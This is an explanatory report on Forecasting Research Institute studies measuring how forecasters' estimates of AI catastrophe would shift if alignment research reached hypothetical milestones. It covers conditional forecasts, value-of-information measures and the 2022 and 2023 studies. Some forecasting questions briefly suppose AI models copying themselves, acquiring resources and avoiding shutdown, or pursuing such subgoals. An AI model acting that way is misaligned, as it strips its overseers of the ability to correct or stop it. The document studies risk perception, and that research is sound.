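# How forecasters' estimates of AI catastrophe respond to hypothetical alignment research milestones

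## What forecasters are asked, and where their estimates start

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Many of its supporters see it as protection against a catastrophe caused by AI. If they are right, a success in the field should lower forecasts of such a catastrophe, and since 2022 researchers have been asking forecasters how much it would lower theirs.

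The problem that alignment research addresses also occurs in everyday life. A firm that wants lasting customers may pay its salespeople for each contract they sign, and some of those contracts will be with people who never pay. An AI system that learns from rewards can likewise pick up an aim close to the intended one and pursue it even where the two differ.

Much of the evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose authors include Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered the study of superforecasters. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions, typically ones that resolve within two years, such as whether a government will fall by June. FRI has had them work on the same questions as AI experts, who know the subject itself. Someone with a heart condition who wants to know their chance of reaching eighty could similarly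 ask a cardiologist, who knows how hearts fail, or an actuary, who knows how often people of that age and history die. The two may well disagree, and it is not obvious whom to believe.

A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely something is if something else happens. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, illustrate this with invented numbers in which learning that a person has been vaccinated halves the chance that they catch the disease. Suppose that chance was initially 10%. These studies call the final outcome of interest the ultimate question, U, so the probability of infection, P(U), is 10%. Vaccination is the event C, and the probability of infection given vaccination, P(U|C), is 5%. The relative risk is P(U|C) divided by P(U), here 0.5. An event is reassuring if its relative risk is below 1 and alarming if it is above 1. In the AI studies, U is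 a catastrophe, usually by 2100, and C is an earlier development. For instance, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, told participants to suppose that a given question had resolved positively by 2030, and then to state their probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

Such an answer does not necessarily measure the causal effect of C. Someone who sees a fire engine outside a house should think a fire there more likely, even though the engine did not cause it. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their experts' forecasts to be causal. When assuming an alignment breakthrough lowers a forecaster's estimate, part of the drop may reflect the breakthrough's effect on the risk, and part may reflect what the forecaster would learn from it, for example that the problem was easier than it had looked.

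A crux is a nearer-term question whose answer would change someone's forecast of the ultimate question. If two people disagree about whether an old car will last the winter, whether a mechanic finds the gearbox sound could be a crux for both. FRI ranks cruxes by value of information, which depends on how likely each answer is and how much it would change the forecast.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and death tolls

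"AI catastrophe" covers several outcomes in this literature, the narrowest of which is extinction. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran in 2022, extinction meant a fall in the world's population below 5,000 people, with AI as the direct or proximate cause. McCaslin and colleagues adopted that definition, which includes events that would have been extremely unlikely without the substantial involvement of AI in the year before.

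Existential catastrophe includes more than extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues also count "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays under $1 trillion a year, or the population under one million, for at least a million years, starting before 2100. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term even more broadly, for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which people could in principle survive.

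Other questions concern death tolls. In the tournament, "catastrophic risk" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about the death of more than 60% in such a period.

Whether forecasters rate AI or nuclear war as the greater danger can depend on which outcome they are asked about. Rose Hadshar, in a post co-authored with FRI on the tournament's AI results, reports that the median superforecaster gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 and AI a 2.13% chance. The same forecasters' median estimate for extinction was about five times as high for AI (0.38%) as for nuclear war (0.074%).

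The estimates have different end dates too. Ord's 10% for unaligned AI covers the period to 2120, while other published estimates stop at 2070. Averaging such figures would have no clear meaning, and a fall in one cannot be treated as a fall in another. Even people who know the figures best can easily mix them up. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, FRI's research director, recalled the tournament's AI extinction estimates as 6% and 1%, which were actually its estimates for extinction from any cause.

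### Kinds of milestone

In this report, a milestone is a stated research result that a forecaster supposes researchers have achieved. Milestones vary widely in strength, and a forecaster who barely changes their estimate in response to a weak one might still change it for a strong one.

At the top is a declared solution to alignment. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a question of this sort about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a system with human-level ability across most mental work. The milestone is that by 2070 there exists a system which answers hard questions in many subjects, programs very well, scores well on the best alignment tests of the day, and strikes experts, when someone surveys them, as aligned. (They phrased the question the other way round, so that "yes" means no such system exists.)

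Progress in a single research agenda, such as interpretability, is a more modest supposition. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside a neural network to explain why it produces the outputs it does. McCaslin and colleagues use "major progress in interpretability by 2030" as an example of a prompt that nobody could resolve as it stands, since people would argue in 2030 over what counts as major. Turning a loose idea like this into a question with fixed rules is called operationalisation. For example, a host who wants to bet on whether a party will be a success might bet on whether at least twenty guests are still there at midnight. FRI's question writers drafted several versions of each idea and looked for cases in which a version would resolve "yes" even though the idea had not been realised, or "no" even though it had. They also moved thresholds that made the answer too close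 to certain. Forecasters respond to the operationalised question, which may differ from the idea that an expert had in mind.

The next level down is results on a particular benchmark or test of robustness. For example, a laboratory might show that its chatbot refuses dangerous requests in 9,999 of 10,000 attempts by hired attackers. Milestones of this kind are the easiest to check, but they are weak evidence about how a far more capable system would behave outside the test.

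The last kind is a change in what researchers believe. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to consider whether their peers would revise their views of AI risk over the coming years. The question specifies no particular discovery. Forecasters suppose only that people whose reasoning they trust have changed their minds, and infer that those people have probably learned something. Forecasters may also be deferring to the group, though Rosenberg and colleagues think this explanation is less likely.

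The strong milestones are hard to define without relying on the weak ones. The question about aligned AGI resolves through test scores and expert opinion, because no more direct measure exists. A favourable resolution means only that a system has passed the tests and convinced the experts, and a system with bad aims might conceivably do both. A forecaster can therefore still see some risk after a "solution", even without doubting that alignment was the main danger.

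### The 2022 tournament

The starting estimates, which limit how far a forecast can fall, come from the tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 forecasters, about half of them superforecasters and half experts in various fields, worked through a four-stage process. In the opening stages, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes them, participants forecast alone and then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers also had the two types exchange arguments and try to persuade each other. Respondents typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

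Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked soon enough to pay people for accuracy, so FRI used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each forecaster gave a personal estimate and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, earning a higher score the closer those predictions came. FRI awarded separate prizes for good written rationales. FRI hoped to give participants a reason to think hard and to explain themselves well enough to improve other people's forecasts.

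The medians in Hadshar's post are as follows.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe (over 10% die within five years) | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
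| Catastrophe (over 10% die within five years) | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The median expert's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 is about eight times the median superforecaster's. Despite their lower estimates, superforecasters, like experts, gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when asked, in the survey after the tournament, to allocate $50 billion in a world with no existing spending.

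These figures should be treated with caution, partly because the expert medians come from about thirty people who were not randomly chosen. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), readers point out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts, across all fields, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Question wording can also have a very large effect. When members of the public gave their extinction estimates as odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. An FRI employee replied that the tournament's participants were probably less easily swayed, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters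 are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the employee cited no test of it on either group.

In both groups, the people who did best on reciprocal scoring, which measures how well they predict others' forecasts, gave lower risks. The median estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, who were only five people. Hadshar cautions against treating this as strong evidence of whom to trust, because the superforecasters' advantage in scoring came from predicting one another, and they are a small social circle whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Later evidence has not settled the question either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress and that short-run accuracy did not correlate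 with views on long-run risk.

The teams' written arguments, in which alignment was one topic among several, help explain the estimates. Pessimists wrote that safety work was falling behind AI development and that people might get only a few attempts at aligning a powerful system. Optimists answered that the field was growing and that AI systems could themselves help with it. But according to Hadshar's summary, the debate centred on whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have any workable means of killing nearly everyone. Several teams focused on the logistics, arguing that two million people live in the Sahara, that uncontacted tribes need nothing from the rest of civilisation, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt any of them down. Forecasters whose low estimates rest on arguments like these are not counting on alignment research to keep the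 risk down, so news of its success would give them little reason to revise.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially shifted the other's views. They find this less consistent with participants patiently weighing evidence than with participants seeking to confirm what they already thought, on questions where embarrassing feedback was decades away. In support, they note that the participants who believed most strongly in AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. Some participants blamed the format instead. One doubted that comment threads could handle such complex questions. Another recalled having a dozen mostly anonymous teammates and waiting more than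 a week for feedback. FRI designed its 2023 follow-up study partly to test such complaints.

The tournament included no conditional questions about AI extinction, according to Hadshar, so it doesn't show how alignment milestones would affect forecasts. The survey afterwards included some, but they supposed only that powerful AI had arrived. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.225% without any condition and 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. AGI here means AI cheap and able enough to replace human labour entirely, or a transformation just as profound. If "transformative AI" arrived by 2070, the medians were 1% for superforecasters and 3% for experts. That term means a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. The survey did not repeat the 5,000-person definition of extinction,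 so the comparison is rough.

The gap between the groups also affects how large any later update looks. Suppose an alignment result halved everyone's estimate of the risk. The median expert's estimate would fall from 3% to 1.5%, and the median superforecaster's from 0.38% to 0.19%. The relative risk is 0.5 for both, but the expert's drop in percentage points is about eight times as large.

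## How the size of an update is measured

Percentage points and relative risk both measure how much a forecast changes if the milestone is reached. Neither reflects how likely the forecaster thinks the milestone is, although that probability limits how much the forecast can change.

### What a forecast implies about failure

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that their train will be late tomorrow. If snow is possible, they probably have a higher figure in mind for a snowy morning and a lower one for a clear morning. The 30% should be the average of the two, weighted by the chance of snow. A forecast of catastrophe works in the same way:

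P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried forecaster who puts the risk at 25% and gives a reassuring event a 20% chance. If the event happens, the forecaster's estimate falls to 6.2%. That possibility contributes 20% of 6.2%, or 1.24 percentage points, to the original 25%. The other 23.76 points must come from the 80% chance that the event doesn't happen, so in that case the estimate must rise to 23.76 ÷ 0.8, or 29.7%.

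Any three of the four probabilities fix the last one. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore asked participants for P(U), P(C) and P(U|C), and calculated the rest:

P(U|not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)] ÷ [1 − P(C)]

Missing an unlikely milestone can't raise a forecaster's estimate by much. If the same forecaster gave a milestone only a 5% chance, and thought reaching it would remove the risk entirely, their estimate after a failure would be 25% ÷ 0.95, or 26.3%. The rise is small because the forecaster already expected the failure when they estimated 25%.

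A forecaster who expects to become more worried on average should be more worried now. One of the sceptics in the 2023 debate reached this conclusion informally. Their estimate of the risk was then 0.000001%. On a call, they said there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would lead them to change it, almost certainly upwards. They then thought their forecast might already be too low, and raised it tenfold.

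The identity also sets a ceiling on alarm. Cases in which C and U both happen are only some of the cases in which U happens, so P(C) × P(U|C) cannot be larger than P(U). Dividing by P(C) gives:

P(U|C) ≤ P(U) ÷ P(C)

A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% and gives a warning sign a 20% chance of appearing can't consistently raise their estimate above 0.5% if it appears. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that such a sceptic also can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that their estimate will end up above 1%. They give this as one reason why questions about the years to 2030 account for so little of the disagreement between the groups.

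There is also a limit to how far very likely good news can lower an estimate. A forecaster might put the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of reaching a milestone at 90%. Even if they think catastrophe is certain without the milestone, their estimate after a success can't fall below 16.7%, because they had already factored the likely success into their 25%.

People sometimes break these rules, but rarely after a reminder. Rosenberg and colleagues collected 647 sets of forecasts and asked participants to revise the inconsistent ones. The researchers then dropped six sets that remained impossible and seven that implied the risk without the event was exactly 0% or 100%, which is possible but which they took to be a mistake. McCaslin and colleagues built a similar check into their survey. When they later asked superforecasters about all sixteen combinations of four events, they showed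 each person the overall P(U) implied by their sixteen answers. These checks catch contradictions, but forecasts that pass them can still be badly wrong.

### Four measures of one update

In the worried forecaster's example, success lowers the estimate by 18.8 percentage points, and the relative risk is about 0.25. The two measures can rank updates differently. A rise from 15% to 18% is thirty times as large in percentage points as a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, but its relative risk is 1.2, compared with 2 for the second rise. Rosenberg and colleagues thought a rise like the second was often more significant, and they chose a logarithmic measure of value of information (VOI) partly for that reason.

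VOI is also an average over the possible answers, because participants were looking for the questions that would change their beliefs most "in expectation", according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Similarly, someone waiting for a medical test result might ask how much they expect to learn from it, given that it will probably come back clear.

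VOI is based on the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The score is zero if they were certain and right, and more negative the lower the probability they gave the true outcome. VOI is how much a forecaster expects their log score on the ultimate question to improve if they learn whether C happens. They calculate it from their own probabilities, so it measures what they expect to learn, whether or not they are right.

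Within each branch, the expected improvement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a forecast that moves from p to q, it is:

KL(q, p) = q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log[(1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)]

If the forecast doesn't move, the divergence is zero. VOI is the average over the two branches:

VOI = P(C) × KL[P(U|C), P(U)] + P(not C) × KL[P(U|not C), P(U)]

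The most informative answer of all would be the answer to the ultimate question itself. A forecaster who learned it would move to 100% or to 0%, and their expected gain would equal the entropy of U, a measure of how uncertain they are to begin with:

H(U) = −P(U) × log P(U) − [1 − P(U)] × log[1 − P(U)]

Entropy is greatest when a forecaster's probability is 50% and close to zero when they are nearly sure either way. Percent of maximum VOI (POM VOI) is VOI divided by this entropy, so it is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that they expect the answer about C to remove.

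For the worried forecaster, with logarithms to base 10, the divergence is about 0.0536 if the event happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't. Weighting these by 20% and 80% gives a VOI of 0.0127. The entropy at 25% is 0.244, so the POM VOI is 0.0127 ÷ 0.244, or about 5%. Learning whether the event happens is therefore worth only about 5% as much as learning the outcome itself, even though the event would cut this person's estimate by three quarters. Rosenberg and colleagues chose these numbers to match the strength of the median worried participant's best crux.

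The matching example for the sceptics is a person whose estimate is 1% and who gives an alarming event a 20% chance. If the event happens, the estimate rises by only 2.4 percentage points, to 3.37%. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41%. The VOI is 0.0023, less than a fifth of the worried forecaster's, but the POM VOI is 9.5%, almost twice the worried forecaster's. Which of the two people has the more informative question therefore depends on the measure.

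The gap between VOI and POM VOI is even wider for someone at 0.1%, the median sceptic's starting estimate. For that person, learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would have a VOI of about 0.0034, roughly a seventieth of the VOI for someone at 25%. Raw VOI would therefore make every question look trivial for the sceptics. McCaslin and colleagues made POM VOI their main measure to avoid penalising people for starting with a low estimate. They developed it after collecting their forecasts, so participants can't have been aiming for a high score on it.

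Both VOI measures depend heavily on P(C), the probability a forecaster gives the event. Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% would raise that to 1% after some event. If they give the event a 5% chance, its POM VOI is about 10.5%. If they give it a 0.3% chance, the same tenfold rise scores about 0.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore separately list "red flags" and "green flags", events that would change forecasts a great deal if they occurred, however unlikely they are. A high VOI shows that a forecaster expects to learn a lot, but only the conditional forecasts show whether the event would raise or lower their estimate.

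### Why warnings outscore good news

For someone who starts with a low estimate, an unlikely warning can have a far higher POM VOI than an equally unlikely piece of good news. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1%, gives an alignment milestone a 5% chance, and believes it would remove the risk completely. The milestone's POM VOI is only about 0.65%, even though no research result could be more reassuring.

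Suppose the same sceptic gives a warning sign a 5% chance and believes a catastrophe can happen only if the warning comes first. If the warning comes, their estimate rises to 2%, which is the ceiling, and if it doesn't, their estimate falls to zero. The POM VOI is about 38%, nearly sixty times as high as for the milestone.

| Starting estimate | Event, with a 5% chance | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't | Relative risk | VOI | POM VOI |
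|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Milestone that removes all risk | 0% | 0.105% | 0 | 0.00002 | 0.65% |
| 0.1% | Warning that carries all the risk | 2% | 0% | 20 | 0.0013 | 38% |
| 25% | Milestone that removes all risk | 0% | 26.3% | 0 | 0.0064 | 2.6% |
| 25% | Warning that makes catastrophe certain | 100% | 21.1% | 4 | 0.032 | 13% |

The sceptic was already 99.9% sure there would be no catastrophe, so becoming completely sure hardly improves their expected score. The milestone will most likely fail anyway, which would move their estimate only from 0.1% to 0.105%. The warning is informative either way, because its arrival multiplies the risk by twenty and its absence, which is much more likely, rules out a catastrophe.

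Measured by VOI, C always provides as much information about U as U provides about C. If the sceptic learned that a catastrophe was going to happen, in the warning case they could infer that the warning would come, which they had thought only 5% likely. In the milestone case they could infer that the milestone would fail, but they were already 95% sure of that.

The same effect is weaker for worried forecasters. For someone at 25%, a milestone with a 5% chance of removing all the risk scores 2.6%, while a warning that has a 5% chance of appearing and would make catastrophe certain scores 13%. Such a warning can't account for the whole 25% risk, so some risk remains if it doesn't appear. The difference between the two scores would disappear for someone at 50%.

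The measure gives a low score to good news that the forecaster doesn't expect. If the sceptic gave the milestone even odds, it would score about 8.8%. If they gave it a 95% chance, it would score 38%, the same as the warning, because failure to reach the milestone would then be a warning with a 5% chance of happening, and catastrophe would be possible only if it happened. But forecasters tend not to expect strong results from alignment research. The median participant on each side of the 2023 debate gave an alignment solution by 2030 a 5% chance. A low score for such a milestone is therefore partly a result of how the measure works.

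The built-in limit only partly explains the sceptics' low scores. The median sceptic's score for the alignment solution was 0.01%, but a sceptic with the same starting estimate could have scored 0.65% by believing that the solution would remove the risk. The sceptics scored lower because they thought a solution would make little difference.

The 38% is also an extreme case, because it requires the risk without the warning to be exactly zero. Rosenberg and colleagues would have dropped such an answer as a probable mistake. If 90% of the sceptic's risk had fallen in cases where the warning occurs, the answer would have passed their check and still scored about 30%.

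### Medians and means

The two FRI studies also differ in how they combine a group's answers. Rosenberg and colleagues mostly report medians, while McCaslin and colleagues report means. Among the eleven sceptics in the debate, the median starting estimate was 0.1% and the mean was 0.54%. Two people's estimates, 3% and 1.5%, account for about three quarters of that mean.

A single person can have an even larger effect on a mean POM VOI. McCaslin and colleagues asked eight superforecasters about a scenario in which, by 2030, AI systems stop a substantial number of people from voting, moving freely or using their money. This question had the highest mean POM VOI of the 2030 questions, 3.55%. One respondent gave the scenario a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That respondent's score was 25%, while the other seven scores averaged about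 0.5%.

The mean relative risk was 13, mostly because of the same person. The others averaged about 1, and three of them would not have changed their estimates at all, so nobody's estimate would have risen by close to thirteenfold.

McCaslin and colleagues defend the mean by arguing that, in a very small sample, one unusual answer may represent a real faction in the wider population. That concern is reasonable, since a median would hide such a faction entirely, but this respondent's answers were unstable. Two months earlier, when participants had about one minute per question instead of about twenty, the same person's score for the same scenario was 1.8%, and the group's mean was 0.26%. The researchers also report a version of the score that compares each answer with the respondent's other answers, so that people who generally give large updates don't dominate. By that measure, the highest-scoring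 question for 2030 was whether extinction-level pathogens would become feasible.

Averaging relative risks can make a fall in forecasters' mean estimate look like a rise. Suppose one forecaster's estimate would fall from 20% to 10% and another's would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Their relative risks are 0.5 and 10, which average to 5.25, suggesting a more than fivefold increase, even though the mean of their estimates would fall from about 10% to 5.5%.

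Medians also cause problems, because the median for each quantity may come from a different person. One question in the debate was whether an evaluation group would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe was 0.1% at the start and 1% if the group found this, which looks like a tenfold increase. But Rosenberg and colleagues give the median update as a rise from 0.1% to 0.25%. The worried forecasters' initial median was 25%, yet in a quicker version of the question their medians were 20% if the evaluators found this and 12% if they didn't. No single forecaster could consistently hold all three estimates, because the initial estimate has to lie between the other two.

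The choice of average also affects comparisons between the studies. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the sceptics' best question for 2030 has a median score of 1.15%, well below the mean score of 3.55% for the top question in McCaslin and colleagues' study. If McCaslin and colleagues had used the median, their top question would have scored below 1%.

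## An eight-week debate between worried experts and sceptics

In April and May 2023, FRI had 22 people debate more closely for eight weeks, partly to find out whether the two sides in the tournament had simply spent too little time on each other's arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in March 2024. Participants also forecast how several successes in alignment research would change their estimates of existential catastrophe, so the study provides some of the most direct evidence on that question.

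### The participants and their task

FRI chose these people because they disagreed. The eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, and FRI expected each of them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them. The medians therefore describe the views of two small, strongly opposed groups, not those of AI researchers or forecasters in general.

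Participants could work three to ten paid hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics spent longer partly because FRI asked them to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on what advanced AI could do to the world, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, usually with a moderator present. Between calls they argued on an online forum.

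By the end, each side could state the other's case well. Sceptics wrote that the concerned group thought alignment was technically hard and that competition would make developers careless, and the concerned group described its own views the same way. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought extinction would require a long chain of unlikely steps and distrusted untested arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that ignorance of each other's arguments was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. They allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach, and some participants still felt misunderstood by the other side.

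The estimates hardly converged. The concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, as six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised theirs. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, but this is weak evidence that anyone had persuaded them. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, a sixth did so only to correct a typing error, and four lowered theirs. The sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

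FRI and the participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks, FRI picked about eleven of the most promising and quickly turned them into forecasting questions, 33 in total. Participants spent about ten minutes on each. FRI then wrote four questions in more detail, based on the most promising topics, and participants spent about an hour on each. All but one of the 37 questions resolve by 2030.

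None of the four detailed questions was about success in alignment research. Forecasters spent about ten minutes thinking about each alignment question, although they had been discussing the subject for weeks.

### What success in alignment research would change

For the strongest milestone in the study, "Alignment solution", participants supposed that by 2030 there was a "theoretical in-principle solution to the alignment problem" and that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed it should work. A panel of experts chosen by the concerned team would decide whether this had happened.

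"Alignment researchers changing minds" would require at least three of five named researchers to say by 2030 that their probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had halved. The five were Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah.

The "No violence LLM" milestone was a large language model (the type of AI system behind chatbots) that would never describe violence in any way, whatever anyone typed into it, and would still perform well across a wide range of tasks. Its developers would have to demonstrate this both "through robust theoretical reasoning" and by showing that the model withstood deliberate attempts to break it.

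The other research questions in the table below are about bad news. "Evidence of misalignment" and its hour-long version are the two forms of the earlier question about self-copying AI models. "IC demonstration" refers to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different aims tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as gathering resources and protecting themselves. The question would resolve positively if there were at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models in different domains pursuing such subgoals.

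All figures are group medians. FRI calculated the "if no" columns from participants' other answers.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes | Concerned: risk if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes | Sceptics: risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment solution | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Alignment researchers changing minds | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
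| No violence LLM | 10% | 8% | 23.75% | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Evidence of misalignment (ten minutes) | 40% | 20% | 12% | 1% | 0.25% | 0.15% |
| Evidence of misalignment (one hour) | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| IC demonstration | 65% | 21% | 21% | 14% | 0.15% | 0.10% |

The two groups agreed about how likely an alignment solution was but disagreed almost completely about how it would affect the risk. It would reassure the concerned group more than any other event in the study, lowering their estimate from an initial median of 25% to about 2%, a relative risk of 0.08. Every concerned participant who answered would have lowered their estimate.

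Rosenberg and colleagues list the solution among the concerned group's green flags. They warn, however, that the concerned team would choose the judges, so the forecasts may mostly reflect how closely participants expected those judges' opinions to follow the real risk.

The remaining 2% is surprisingly low, given what some concerned participants wrote elsewhere. One, under the alias Teshi, called the leading laboratories reckless and said they were not using simple safety measures. Another, Riley, thought developers had strong incentives to press ahead whether or not anyone had solved alignment. Finding a solution would not make a careless company use it. Either the concerned group thought developers would mostly adopt a known solution, or they expected a world that had found one by 2030 to be safer in other ways too.

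The sceptics' median estimate was 0.10% with or without a solution. Their median value of information was slightly above zero, so at least half of those who answered would have changed their estimates a little. A score of that size is equivalent to a drop from 0.1% to about 0.08%.

The groups disagreed even though both thought powerful AI was likely this century. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, compared with 88% in the concerned group. But the median sceptic did not expect AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, while the concerned group's median date was 2045. When FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low human well-being and the loss of half the population, the groups' medians were much closer, at 30% for the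 sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

Many sceptics also expected ordinary testing, restrictions and guardrails to be good enough, even if imperfect. An alignment solution would therefore protect them from a danger they thought people would probably handle anyway, or that would come after 2100. Their median would fall most, by half to 0.05%, if AI investment collapsed to a quarter of its 2021 level or less, because the resulting delay reassured them more than an alignment solution did.

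The concerned group thought the named researchers becoming less worried was four times as likely as anyone solving alignment. They evidently believed that these researchers could find good reasons for optimism without a full solution. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't have changed their estimates if the researchers had become less worried, and the other two would have become less worried themselves. One sceptic, Gus, explained that the researchers seemed to think very differently, so if their arguments were unconvincing now, a change in their conclusions need not be convincing either.

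Sceptics did respond to a change of mind among people like themselves. If the median superforecaster from the tournament came to put the risk at 5% or more by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1%. This was the sceptics' highest-scoring question for 2030, while the concerned group's was the one about researchers changing their minds.

Several concerned participants said the model that never describes violence reassured them because the milestone required theoretical reasoning. One of them, Ume, wrote that this would take very advanced interpretability, and another, Wesley, considered it almost as hard as alignment itself. If a company blocked every violent sentence with a filter but couldn't explain why the filter would always work, it would not meet the condition. The fall to 8% is thus a response to a large advance in understanding language models, and a high score on a refusal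 test would probably have had a much smaller effect.

Both groups regarded instrumental convergence as important to the risk, but "IC demonstration" set the bar too low, and the question had no value of information for the median person in either group. Ume thought demonstrations of instrumental convergence would be easy to produce, and Gus had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have one. Wesley thought the answer depended so heavily on who was judging that the forecast was almost meaningless.

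### Large falls with small scores

Solving alignment would cut the concerned group's median estimate of AI catastrophe by more than 90%, but the milestone's median POM VOI was only 1.51%, mainly because the group gave it a 5% chance of happening.

The VOI formula can be applied to the group's medians as if they belonged to one person. A 5% chance that the estimate falls to 2% and a 95% chance that it ends up at 23.8% imply an initial estimate of about 22.7%. This differs from the 25% reported at the start partly because participants revised their overall estimates during the study, according to the notes in *adversarial-collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's public archive of the data and code. The POM VOI for this hypothetical person is about 1.8%, close to the reported median. Almost all of it comes from the unlikely case in which researchers find a solution.

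Now suppose that the solution has a 50% chance, while the initial estimate stays at 22.7% and the estimate after success stays at 2%. Failure would then raise the estimate to about 43%, and the POM VOI would be about 27%. The milestone would be exactly as reassuring as before, but its score would be fifteen times as high. (Starting from 25% instead gives scores of about 2% and 30%.)

Someone who became that hopeful about alignment research would probably also become less worried about AI. If they still thought the risk without a solution was 23.8%, even odds of a solution would lower their current estimate to 12.9%, and the POM VOI would be about 16%. The concerned group thinks a solution would remove most of the risk but is unlikely to be found, which partly explains both why their risk estimate is high and why their expected update is small.

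Combining medians in this way can also exaggerate how much the typical concerned participant would have updated, as it does for two of the questions. For the researchers' change of mind, the combined medians give a POM VOI of about 6%, while the reported median was 2.43%. The 2.43% comes from Riley, whose estimate would have gone from 30% to 15% if the researchers became less worried and to 33.8% if they didn't. For the model that never describes violence, the combined medians give about 1.5%, while the reported median was 0.49%.

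### Policy questions

Participants answered similar questions about what governments might do by 2030. One was about enforced international agreements to stop or pause research on AI capabilities for at least six months. Another was about a US rule requiring developers to test AI systems before deploying them. FRI also asked about an intergovernmental organisation for AI safety that included the US and China and had a budget of at least $20 million. People running alignment organisations would also have to believe that its leaders understood the existential risks.

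Two more questions used a list of twelve ideas for US AI policy by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. The quick version required the government to be implementing at least four of them, and the hour-long version required it to have formally implemented at least five.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if yes | Concerned: risk if no | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if yes | Sceptics: risk if no |
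|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | 5% | 9% | 21.75% | 3% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| Required testing | 80% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Four of twelve policies (ten minutes) | 65% | 20% | 22.9% | 15% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Five of twelve policies (one hour) | 36% | 18% | 27.8% | 50% | 0.10% | 0.14% |
| Intergovernmental safety body | 25% | 17% | 22.2% | 15% | 0.10% | 0.12% |

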